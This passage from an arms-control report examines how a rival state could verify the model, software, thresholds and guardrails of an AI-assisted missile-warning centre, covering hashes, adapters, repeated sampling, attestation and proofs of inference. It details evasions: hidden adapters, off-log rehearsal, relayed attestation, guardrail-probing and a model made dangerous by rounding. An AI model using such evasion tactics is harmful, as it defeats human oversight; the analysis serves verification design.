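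Keeping thresholds secret is more important than it would be if the model were secret too. State B has its own copy of the weights, so if it knew that the alarm sounded at 90%, it could test attack plans on its copy until one scored 89%. It would still have to guess State A's prompt and sensor data, but State A would be unwise to rely on that.

State A could keep the exact threshold secret and prove only that it lies within an agreed range. But if State B knows that the threshold is at least 90%, it knows that a score of 89% won't set off the alarm. State A could reduce this problem by agreeing to a minimum only for severe actions, such as recommending a launch, and keeping the threshold for waking the duty officer secret. State B would then know that weak evidence can't lead to a launch recommendation, but it couldn't count on weak evidence going unnoticed.

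Limits on civilian deaths raise a similar problem. According to B., attacks became difficult when the limit in Gaza fell to five, because officers could no longer bomb a house with a whole family inside. An enemy who knew the limit could exploit it. Past limits are less sensitive. +972 Magazine reports that General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against ISIS, told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Disclosure after a war could help State B judge whether State A had kept its promises, but it would come too late to prevent a violation.

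The classification rules reveal the most about tactics, since they show which approaches a ship or battery is prepared for and which it might miss. State A would probably refuse to disclose them, for good military reasons.

A declaration about any of these settings can also go out of date almost immediately. The order that led to the loss of the F-18 was five words long, and State A could switch its centre from waiting for approval to acting without it just as quickly. State B would therefore need evidence from the machine itself of which settings are in use throughout the agreement.

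## The software around the model and who runs it

Thresholds and operating modes are settings in the software that connects the model to the rest of the warning centre. This software receives each new warning, sends it to the model, reads the reply and sends output to the officers. State A or its contractor writes the software, and a hash of the model's weights does not cover any of it.

### What the software controls

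The table shows how State A could make the same verified model part of a more cautious or a harsher system.

| What State A chooses | Cautious version | Harsher version |
|---|---|---|
| When the model runs | After two sensors report a launch | After any single report |
| Which tools it can use | Archive search, a request for another radar scan | The same tools, plus one that raises the alert level |
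| Sampling temperature | Low, so unlikely answers almost never appear | High, so they appear often |
| How many times it runs for each warning | Once | Until it recommends a strike |
| Guardrails | Block a launch recommendation that rests on one sensor | Block a reply that questions the sensors |
| How a reply becomes an action | An officer reads the whole reply | A program reduces the reply to one of four alert codes |

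A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to do anything else. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. If one of the tools raises the alert level, the model can raise it without an officer, but without that tool the same model can only give advice.

Access to tools already makes a difference in ordinary office work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who uses Anthropic's Claude at home and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform at work. The official said they got as much done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil doesn't let other programs call its models or let users build agents. The models also differ, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

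The last row of the table involves a judgement that the table doesn't show. Suppose the model writes, "Prepare to respond if a second sensor confirms the launch," and a program has to choose between logging the event, waking the duty officer, raising the alert level and recommending a launch. Any of the first three would be reasonable. State A's programmers settle such cases when they write the conversion rules, possibly without thinking of them as policy.

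### Adapters and reduced-precision copies

The software also loads the model, and at this point State A can change how the model behaves without changing the file that State B has checked. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train to specialise a model for a task. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. With an adapter, the program computes

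Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter that narrows to eight numbers between A and B needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

State A can keep the adapter matrices A and B in a separate file. The hash of W then still matches, even though the layer behaves as if its weights were W + BA. An adapter is therefore a form of retraining that a hash of the original weights can't detect, and the main reason to check the weights was to rule out retraining. The check on the inference program prevents this only if the program can't load any other weights. If State A has a legitimate need for an adapter, State B needs a hash and a copy of it, and has to test the model with the adapter attached.

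Reduced-precision copies cause the opposite problem, because the hash no longer matches even when the model's behaviour has barely changed. Developers often round a model's weights so that it runs faster on fewer chips. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, so a weight of 0.137 might become 0.15. If State A used such a copy honestly, it would still appear to have broken the agreement.

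The two states can solve this by agreeing on the rounding program. State B runs the program on its own copy and compares the hash of the result with State A's. It should then repeat its safety tests on the rounded copy, since small rounding errors can change the model's answer in close cases, and a trainer could deliberately make a model that becomes more dangerous after rounding.

### Asking until the model recommends a strike

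Suppose the verified model recommends a strike in 5% of independent runs on one ambiguous warning. If State A's software runs the model 20 times and keeps a strike recommendation whenever it gets one, the centre's strike rate for this warning rises from 5% to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). With 90 runs, it reaches 99%.

State B could check the weights, the prompt and the sensor data and find nothing wrong, because the model did produce the recommendation from those inputs. The officer who reads the recommendation may not know about the other 19 answers either.

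Temperature changes the probability of each possible next token. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the whole reply is a single token, either "strike" or "wait", and the odds of "strike" are 1 to 19 at a temperature of 1. The odds become 1 to 361 (19²) at a temperature of 0.5, and about 1 to 4.4 (√19) at a temperature of 2.

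| Temperature | Strike rate with one run | Strike rate if any of 20 runs is enough | Strike rate if more than half of 20 runs must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 98% | under 0.1% |

Real recommendations contain many tokens, and temperature affects each of them, so the numbers would be less regular. But every cell of the table uses the same weights, and the strike rate ranges from almost zero to 98%.

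The last column also shows why State B shouldn't ask for a ban on repeated runs. A majority vote removes flukes and would make the centre safer in this example. State B needs to know how many answers the software collects and how it combines them.

The calculation assumes that the model's answer to the same warning varies from run to run. A model could also average 5% by always recommending a strike for one warning in 20 and never for the others, in which case asking again would not change the answer. Real models fall between these two cases. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, repeated runs gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of escalation prompts.

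State A's programmers could also create this problem by accident. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 5% of runs, recommends waiting in 20% and asks for more information in 75%. The next program in the chain accepts only "strike" or "wait", so the software discards every other reply and runs the model again. The programmer only meant to handle replies in the wrong format, but the centre now recommends a strike in 5 of every 25 accepted answers, or 20%, which is four times the original rate.

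### Fixed seeds and complete logs

Computers usually generate "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. The same seed, weights, input and software should give the same answer every time. If State A has to use one particular seed for a warning, asking 20 times produces the same answer each time.

This works only if State A can't choose the seed, since otherwise it could try 20 seeds and report the one that led to a strike. To prevent this, State A could commit to its inputs before State B supplies a random number as the seed, so that State A couldn't know in advance what answer the seed would give. But State B would have to respond while State A was deciding whether State B had attacked it, and each request would reveal that State A was assessing a warning. State B could deliver a sealed device containing seeds in advance, but State A would probably be reluctant to install a rival's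 hardware in its warning centre.

A fixed seed also doesn't stop State A from rewording the input, and each new wording offers another chance of a strike recommendation.

State B might replay an accurate record and get a different answer because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the sixteenth decimal place. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling, and the tiny differences occasionally change a word in the model's output. An inference program can prevent this by fixing the order, which usually makes it slower.

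A complete log would expose repeated querying more directly. The software numbers every call and records its input, seed, temperature and answer, including discarded answers. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry. If State B regularly receives the latest hash, State A can't later delete entry 12 without breaking the chain of hashes. An inspector who reads the log will see 20 calls and the one answer that State A kept.

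But State A can rehearse on computers that don't write to the log, then make a single logged call with a wording that produced a strike recommendation. A seed that State B supplies afterwards would make rehearsal less reliable, so the two measures work better together. They still wouldn't help much if State A found a wording that produced a strike recommendation with almost any seed. The log would also contain State A's most sensitive intelligence, and State B would normally read it only after the crisis.

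### The dispute over AI in Pentagon networks

So far, this report has treated State A as a single actor that controls all of its software. In practice, an armed force often buys its model from a company, and the two may disagree about who controls the software around it. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, spent much of 2026 in court over such a disagreement.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon began using special versions of the model, called Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic protects its commercial model by training it, by monitoring its use with software that can sometimes intervene, and by making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had a weaker monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything,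 and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. In the notation of the first section, the company had shaped M but controlled no part of G.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's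 products. A few days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

One of the Pentagon's concerns, according to a memo, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static and that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and the court treated these points as undisputed. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in April, according to Newsday.

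Without this access, Anthropic also may not know what the military does with its model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and that he said he did not know.

OpenAI reached a different deal for classified networks on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud and OpenAI runs the safety software around them. That software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or replies into allowed and forbidden kinds, and OpenAI can update them. Some OpenAI staff have security clearances and work alongside the military. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently that nobody uses its models to conduct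 mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it.

The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than those three limits. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen it. The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deployment doesn't provide. Even if that is true of drones, a cloud-only deployment offers no protection in a missile-warning centre, which can send its data to a cloud model and receive a recommendation over the same network. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's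 safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor just after the Pentagon had cut ties with his company.

The Pentagon also wanted models that refused less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. The Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains the phrase.

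The documents show that the Pentagon asked for such models, but not that it got them. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The contract OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading as the one containing the clause, but the government blacked out its text. It also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

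Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down one designation. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

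That concern can make sense even if Anthropic has no access to its deployed models, because a model's training may lead it to refuse requests. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency.

The appeals court's decision is the latest ruling, but Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.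 A senior official told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September 10.

### What a foreign verifier would get from each arrangement

If State A bought its model on Anthropic's terms, State B could check the weights fairly easily, because a static model keeps the same hash until State A replaces the whole file. But the company couldn't see the prompts, how many times State A ran the model or how it converted replies into alerts, so it could tell State B nothing about them.

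State B might also have no copy of the model to test. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, and a state is unlikely to want its contractor to give them to a rival. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using its models. Without a copy, State B could confirm that the model had not changed but could not find out how it behaves. A model with publicly available weights would avoid this problem, but everyone else could study it too.

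OpenAI's arrangement lets someone outside the armed forces monitor the software. A vendor that runs the cloud service could count the calls, notice 20 runs for one warning and block a forbidden use. But the vendor can update its classifiers at any time, and State B would need a new hash and a new round of tests after each update. OpenAI's announced ban on domestic surveillance does not protect State B, and none of the announced limits restricts how harshly a model may assess a warning if an officer makes the final decision.

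The bigger problem is that the vendor answers to State A. Its staff need State A's security clearances, and State A's secrecy laws can stop them from reporting what they see. State A may also be able to force the vendor to cooperate. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. A government with such powers could order a vendor to loosen a guardrail and keep quiet about it. State B should therefore give the vendor's assurance little more weight than State A's own.

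It might deserve slightly more weight, because involving a company means more people have to keep the secret, and Anthropic did object publicly. But a vendor's resistance protects State B only until State A finds a replacement, and the Pentagon had several within months.

The "minimal refusal rates" clause illustrates when a hash of the weights would help. Training a model to refuse less changes its weights, so the hash would reveal that State A had swapped the disclosed model for the new version. But if the refusals come from a separate guardrail, State A could switch it off without changing the hash. State B should therefore prefer limits that are part of the weights, or insist on separate proof that the guardrail ran.

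When a military uses models from several vendors, the surrounding software also determines which model's output is used. The Pentagon now wants more than one company's models available so that it doesn't depend on a single supplier. If State A did the same, State B would need a hash for each model and the rule for selecting among them. Suppose three approved models recommend a strike for a certain warning in 5%, 10% and 20% of runs. Software that runs each model once and uses the harshest answer would recommend a strike about 32% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Each model would pass its own check, even though the combined system recommends a strike more often than any of them.

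Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies' own statements, a court case and a lawsuit to obtain documents. State B couldn't count on similar disclosures from a country with weaker courts or a less independent press. Even in the United States, the documents arrived months after the deals, with important sections blacked out, and the government's own lawyer couldn't reliably say which version of a contract was final. Even a complete contract would show State B only what the software is supposed to do.

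## Proving which configuration is running

To learn what the software actually does, State B needs evidence from the machine that runs it. Many modern processors can provide some because they contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter, and can sign a statement about the software inside it. Producing such a statement for someone who can't inspect the machine is called remote attestation. Cloud companies offer it to customers who don't want the company to see their data. State B is in a similar position, but a rival's armed forces operate the machine.

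### How a machine proves what it has loaded

In the warning centre, attestation would work like this:

1. State A shows State B the source code of the centre's software. State B builds the program itself and works out what its hash should be.
2. The centre's machine starts up. The trusted hardware hashes the program as it loads and stores the result, called a measurement, where the program can't change it.
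3. State B sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the challenge together, using a private key that stays in the chip.
5. State B checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurement with the hash from step 1.

Without the challenge, State A could save Monday's report, install different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

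A valid report describes the machine at the time of the challenge. Suppose State B sends one challenge an hour on average, at random times, and State A needs to run different software for only ten minutes. The chance that no challenge arrives in those ten minutes is e^(−1/6), or about 85%.

A key that the software creates at startup makes this kind of swap easier to detect. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a key in CORDE, a system that records what an AI service discloses about its users. CORDE's log service creates the key inside the trusted environment and can't recover it after a complete crash. If State A's centre worked the same way, restarting the machine with other software would destroy the key, and State B would see a new one at its next challenge. But the key wouldn't reveal whether State A had left the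 approved machine running and was doing its real work on another.

### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at startup. If an officer later types a new alarm threshold into a console, the measurement stays the same. State B can't detect anything that arrives after startup unless the measured program checks or records it.

Even the model's weights are usually loaded later, because they are too large to include in the program. CORDE puts the expected hashes of the weights in the measured software. A loading program compares the downloaded files with those hashes and starts the model only if they match. The measurement therefore covers the weights indirectly, because State A would have to change the measured software to load a different model. CORDE's attestation also covers the software images, the storage they can use and the commands that start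 them, which can set options such as the maximum input length.

Shiina and colleagues don't list the system prompt among the things CORDE measures. State A's programmers could protect it in the same way as the weights, by putting its hash in the measured program and writing the program so that it won't run with any other prompt. State B would have to ask for this.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) does check the system prompt. Designed for organisations whose AI agents work together, ATI compares an agent's model, its approved tool and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. In a simulation with five models, an attacker replaced the agent's instructions with malicious ones. Without ATI, the attack failed 27% of the time, because the model refused to cooperate. With the hash check, it failed every time. ATI also stopped every attempt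 to substitute another model, all of which succeeded without it.

These results show that the comparison works, as expected, since a changed prompt has a different hash. They don't show whether a dishonest operator could get around it, because the simulation ran in a single process on one computer, with no signed reports or trusted hardware. Nguyen and Husain have also released a version in which the computer running the agent reports what it is running, but they acknowledge that ATI can't detect false reports from a compromised computer. State A controls the computer running the agent in the warning centre.

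A designer can also leave a gap by accident. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that runs AI agents under a regulator's supervision. For each request, the system works out which operations the agent needs and installs filters that block all others. The hardware makes its measurement before these filters are installed, so the signed report can't show directly that they are in place. Duddu and colleagues point this out and propose adding the filters to the measurement, but they haven't built this yet. State B would need to look for similar gaps in any software that State A proposed.

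### From loaded software to a particular answer

State A might want to prove that its machine loaded a certain configuration, that this configuration produced a certain recommendation, or that the configuration is acceptable. A signed measurement supports only the claim about loading. The centre could load the approved software in the morning and still base its evening recommendation on output from another machine.

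The measured program can connect an answer to the software by hashing the input and the answer and having the hardware sign that hash along with the measurement. KNOX does something similar for every step of an agent's work. It records hashes of the model's weights, input and output each time the model runs, as well as each action the agent proposes and whether a monitoring program allowed it. The records form a hash chain, like the query log in the previous section, and the hardware signs the end of the chain once per run. This added less than 1% to the running time in tests with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The trusted environment itself slows the model by less than 7%, according to earlier benchmarks.

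If State A's software kept asking the model until it recommended a strike on the 20th try, a KNOX-style chain would contain all 20 answers. But KNOX loses the whole run, including its records, if the machine crashes or the operator kills the process. If officers could read an answer before the hardware signed the chain, they could kill every run in which the model recommended waiting.

CORDE doesn't let any user data leave the trusted environment until a separate log service confirms that it has stored a record of the disclosure. If State A's centre applied this rule to the model's answers, no officer could see an answer that wasn't already in the log. The delay would be small. In a benchmark of 723 tasks in simulated versions of consumer apps such as Amazon and Spotify, recording every outgoing request made the average task 0.44% slower.

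State B must also be sure it is reading the log the centre writes to. State A could run two log services with the same approved software, write to one and show State B the other, and both would pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by tying the AI service to one log's startup key, which the reader can check. When a reader asks for the log, the service signs a fresh random number from the reader together with the number of the latest entry, n. The reader then checks that every entry from 1 to n is there. State A could still refuse to hand over the log or claim it was lost in a crash, but it couldn't pass off a shortened log as complete.

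The CORDE benchmark also suggests that rounding differences need not spoil the replay of a record. Qwen3-32B gave matching responses with and without the log in all 723 tasks when the temperature was 0 and a setting stopped other requests from affecting the model's calculations. State B could therefore reasonably treat a mismatch under these conditions as suspicious, at least on the same type of hardware.

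### Attesting to a test result

If State A's contractor refuses to release the weights, State B has no copy of the model to test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test the model without one. State A would load the encrypted weights into a trusted environment, and State B would load its encrypted test questions. The program inside would run the test and publish the score with a signed statement containing hashes of the model, test code and questions. Neither state would see what the other had loaded. When the centre later used the model, the hardware could sign each prompt and answer together with the model's hash and test score.

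This gives State B some evidence about whether the model is acceptable, but only for the situations tested. The test should also use the centre's real system prompt.

The prototype was slow because its trusted environment had no graphics processor. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and each token cost about 48 times as much. (Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7, but this matches their price for an ordinary processor without the trusted environment.) At that speed, a 200-token recommendation would take almost two minutes, a long time during a missile warning. These numbers are already out of date, since CORDE and KNOX both ran on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which have their own trusted mode.

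### Proof that a guardrail ran

State B may care less about the details of State A's prompt than about a few firm limits. For example, the two states could agree on a guardrail that blocks any launch recommendation based on a single sensor. State A would then have to prove that the guardrail ran, and would prefer to do so without revealing its prompt.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for commercial AI agents. A public program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The trusted hardware measures this program at startup. The developer then loads the agent, including its private instructions, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement and a hash of the input and answer. Anyone with the public code can check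 that the answer came through the guardrail, while the agent stays secret.

This design deliberately loads part of the system after the measurement, which is usually a weakness. It is secure only if the measured program controls the agent completely. If the agent can run its own commands inside the trusted environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load text, such as prompts, but not their own code. State A could probably accept that rule for a system that reads warnings and writes recommendations.

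Jin and colleagues tested whether their system would detect three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed statement 100 times, and the agent's answer 100 times. The system detected every change. This is good evidence that the software works as intended, but the tests didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to trick the guardrail.

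The trusted environment made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower. With Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, a check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42, and an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added 0.1 seconds, bringing the total delay to about one second, which would matter little to a warning centre with several minutes to decide. The machine cost about 18 times as much to rent as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

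The quality of the guardrail is a bigger concern. On a set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. The 46% it missed would still have come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. They also warn that a developer can study the public guardrail and look for inputs that fool it. State A could do this in private, and would need to find only one wording that got through.

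A guardrail that follows an exact rule would be harder to fool. KNOX combines fixed rules with a language model that judges questions about privacy law. The fixed rules, such as comparing each proposed action with a list of expected ones, made no mistakes in the tests. When the agent ran on Gemma-3-12B, the language model judge let through about 18% of the disclosures that broke the law. A requirement that the recommendation be proportionate can't be written as an exact rule, but a requirement that at least two sensors report the launch can, provided that the program receives the sensor reports separately instead of relying on the model's count.

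The experiments were also limited because all the models, including Llama Guard 3, ran on outside companies' computers. Only the program that called them ran inside the trusted environment. The signed statement therefore showed that the program had requested a safety check, but not which model weights were used for it. State B should insist that both the main model and any guardrail model run inside the trusted environment.

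The table compares the five designs by the claims they support.

| Design | What was loaded | What produced an answer | Whether it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORDE, by Shiina and colleagues | Software, startup commands and weights | Not its purpose, though it logs all data that leaves | No judgement; users read the log |
| ATI, by Nguyen and Husain | Model, tools and system prompt, if the operator reports honestly | A log of actions, with the model that took each one | Only a match with an approved version |
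| KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues | Software and weights, but not directly the later filters | Yes, for every step | Fixed rules, and a fallible judge for legal questions |
| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | Model, test code and test data | Yes, for every prompt and answer | A test score |
| Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues | The guardrail and the program around it, but not the agent | Shows that the answer passed through the guardrail | The guardrail's verdict, which may be wrong |

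No single design in the table would give State B everything it needs, but their methods can be combined. A program for the warning centre could check the hashes of the weights and prompt as it loads them, apply an exact guardrail, and log every answer before releasing it. State B would still have to decide whether the prompt and the guardrail were acceptable.

### Whom State B has to trust

All of these designs except the ATI simulation depend on somebody's honesty or hardware. State B must first trust the chip's maker, because the maker's certificate is its only reason to believe that a signature came from a real chip. If the maker certified a key that State A held on an ordinary computer, State A could sign any measurement it liked. State A will probably want the chips in its warning centre to come from its own country or an ally. State B would then depend on a company that State A may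 be able to coerce, which is the same problem it would have with a software vendor.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same process on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which one to trust. State A could run the model on one chip from a maker it trusts and another from a maker State B trusts, and compare the answers. It would have to defeat both chips to fake a result. But this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in either chip could expose the data, and State A would be putting its most sensitive intelligence into hardware its rival had recommended.

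The signing keys are another point of failure. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can forge reports for software that never ran, and State B cannot tell them apart from real ones.

State A's physical possession of the machine may be the hardest problem. A cloud customer mainly worries about a provider's software or a dishonest employee, while State A owns the building, controls who enters it and can work on the machine for years. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop attackers with physical access, whereas Duddu and colleagues leave such attackers out of their threat model. Excluding them looks wiser, since researchers have already compromised hardware of this kind.

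State A might be able to deceive State B without breaking the chip. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip somewhere ran the approved software, but it doesn't show that the centre's officers were looking at that chip's output. State A could forward every challenge to a machine elsewhere that runs the approved software, while the officers use a different one. To rule this out, State B's inspectors would have to record the chip's identity when State A installs it, and check from time to time that the machine is still connected to the sensors and alarms. Those checks would bring inspectors back into the centre, where State A least wants them.

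Civilian designs also assume that providers care about their reputation. CORDE relies on the provider avoiding any cheating that users could notice, because the provider would lose their trust. This assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its customers, but less so for a government that has decided to start a war.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. That seems right if "adequate" means State B could rely on one mechanism alone. Attestation could still make cheating harder. Instead of changing a prompt in seconds, State A would have to defeat a chip, coerce a manufacturer or run a hidden second system, and each of these involves more people and carries some risk of discovery.

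### Mathematical proofs of what a model computed

State B could avoid trusting a chip if State A proved its calculations mathematically. In a proof of inference, the deployer produces a file showing that a model with committed weights gives a particular output for a particular input. The verifier can check the file with much less work than running the model. If checking the file reveals nothing else, such as the weights, the file is a zero-knowledge proof.

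Multiplying tables of numbers is a simpler example of how checking a result can take far less computation than producing it. Suppose State A claims that multiplying tables X and Y gives table Z. Each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying X and Y the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. State B can check the claim by picking a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and testing whether X(Yr) = Zr, which takes only about 50 million. If Z is wrong anywhere, X(Yr) and Zr will almost certainly differ. The method works only if State A fixes Z before it learns r, since otherwise it could design an error that r doesn't reveal. Proofs of inference use more elaborate random checks that cover every step of the model and don't require the verifier to hold the weights.

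Such proofs used to be practical only for small models, but this has changed quickly.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested a system called DeepProve on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. DeepProve needed almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads to prove a run of the large version with 16 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took about six and a half minutes to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) then proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a model with about 400 billion parameters.

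| System | Model | Parameters | What it proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | A run on 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, the next token after 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

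Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, but the comparison is rough because the hardware differs.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A company that answers millions of questions a day would find this expensive, but a missile-warning centre might not. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proofs for three warnings a day would cost less than 20 cents. State A can also produce the proof after the model responds, so it doesn't have to delay the response. Two months before Sable appeared, Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of inference were roughly five to ten years from deployment, largely because of their cost. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for a centre with so few requests.

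Sable can also prove how the answer was sampled from the model. The proof covers the whole answer, including where it stops, so State A couldn't cut off the end of a recommendation. State A also couldn't choose a random seed to get the answer it wants, because the seed depends on a number that the verifier supplies. The method requires whole-number arithmetic, which also removes the rounding differences that can make a replay give a different result.

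Whole-number arithmetic changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual one agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of cases. Two related models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the whole-number version is not much worse. But State B would have to treat it as a different model and run its escalation tests on that version.

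The main obstacle for State A is secrecy, because Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge and the verifier needs to know the prompt and the answer. If State B already has the weights, it has little use for such a proof, because it could itself run the agreed whole-number version of the model on the prompt. Sable would help more if a third country without the computing power to run the model had to judge a dispute. FlashProve hides the weights, which would help if State A's contractor refused to release them.

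State A would also want to hide the prompt and the sensor data. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to hide standing instructions and any material the operator adds, while still proving that the answer follows from them. The work is at an early stage. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller than the one Sable handled, took 450 seconds. Song has also not yet proved that this version of the system reveals nothing.

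FlashProve-Next also saves work by checking only a random sample of the calculations. With its default settings, an operator could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model for every answer, but it is far too loose for a warning centre, where changing one word can turn "wait" into "strike". Song can lower the limit to 10%, which makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, but that is still far above the 0.5% that one word makes up in a 200-word recommendation.

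Even an exact proof shows only that State A has a valid calculation. As Song points out for FlashProve-Next, it doesn't show which machine did the calculation. State A could run the model 20 times with different wordings and prove only the run that recommended a strike. It could also base its decision on another model and produce a proof from the approved one afterwards. Attestation is better suited to these problems because a measured program can log every run as it happens.

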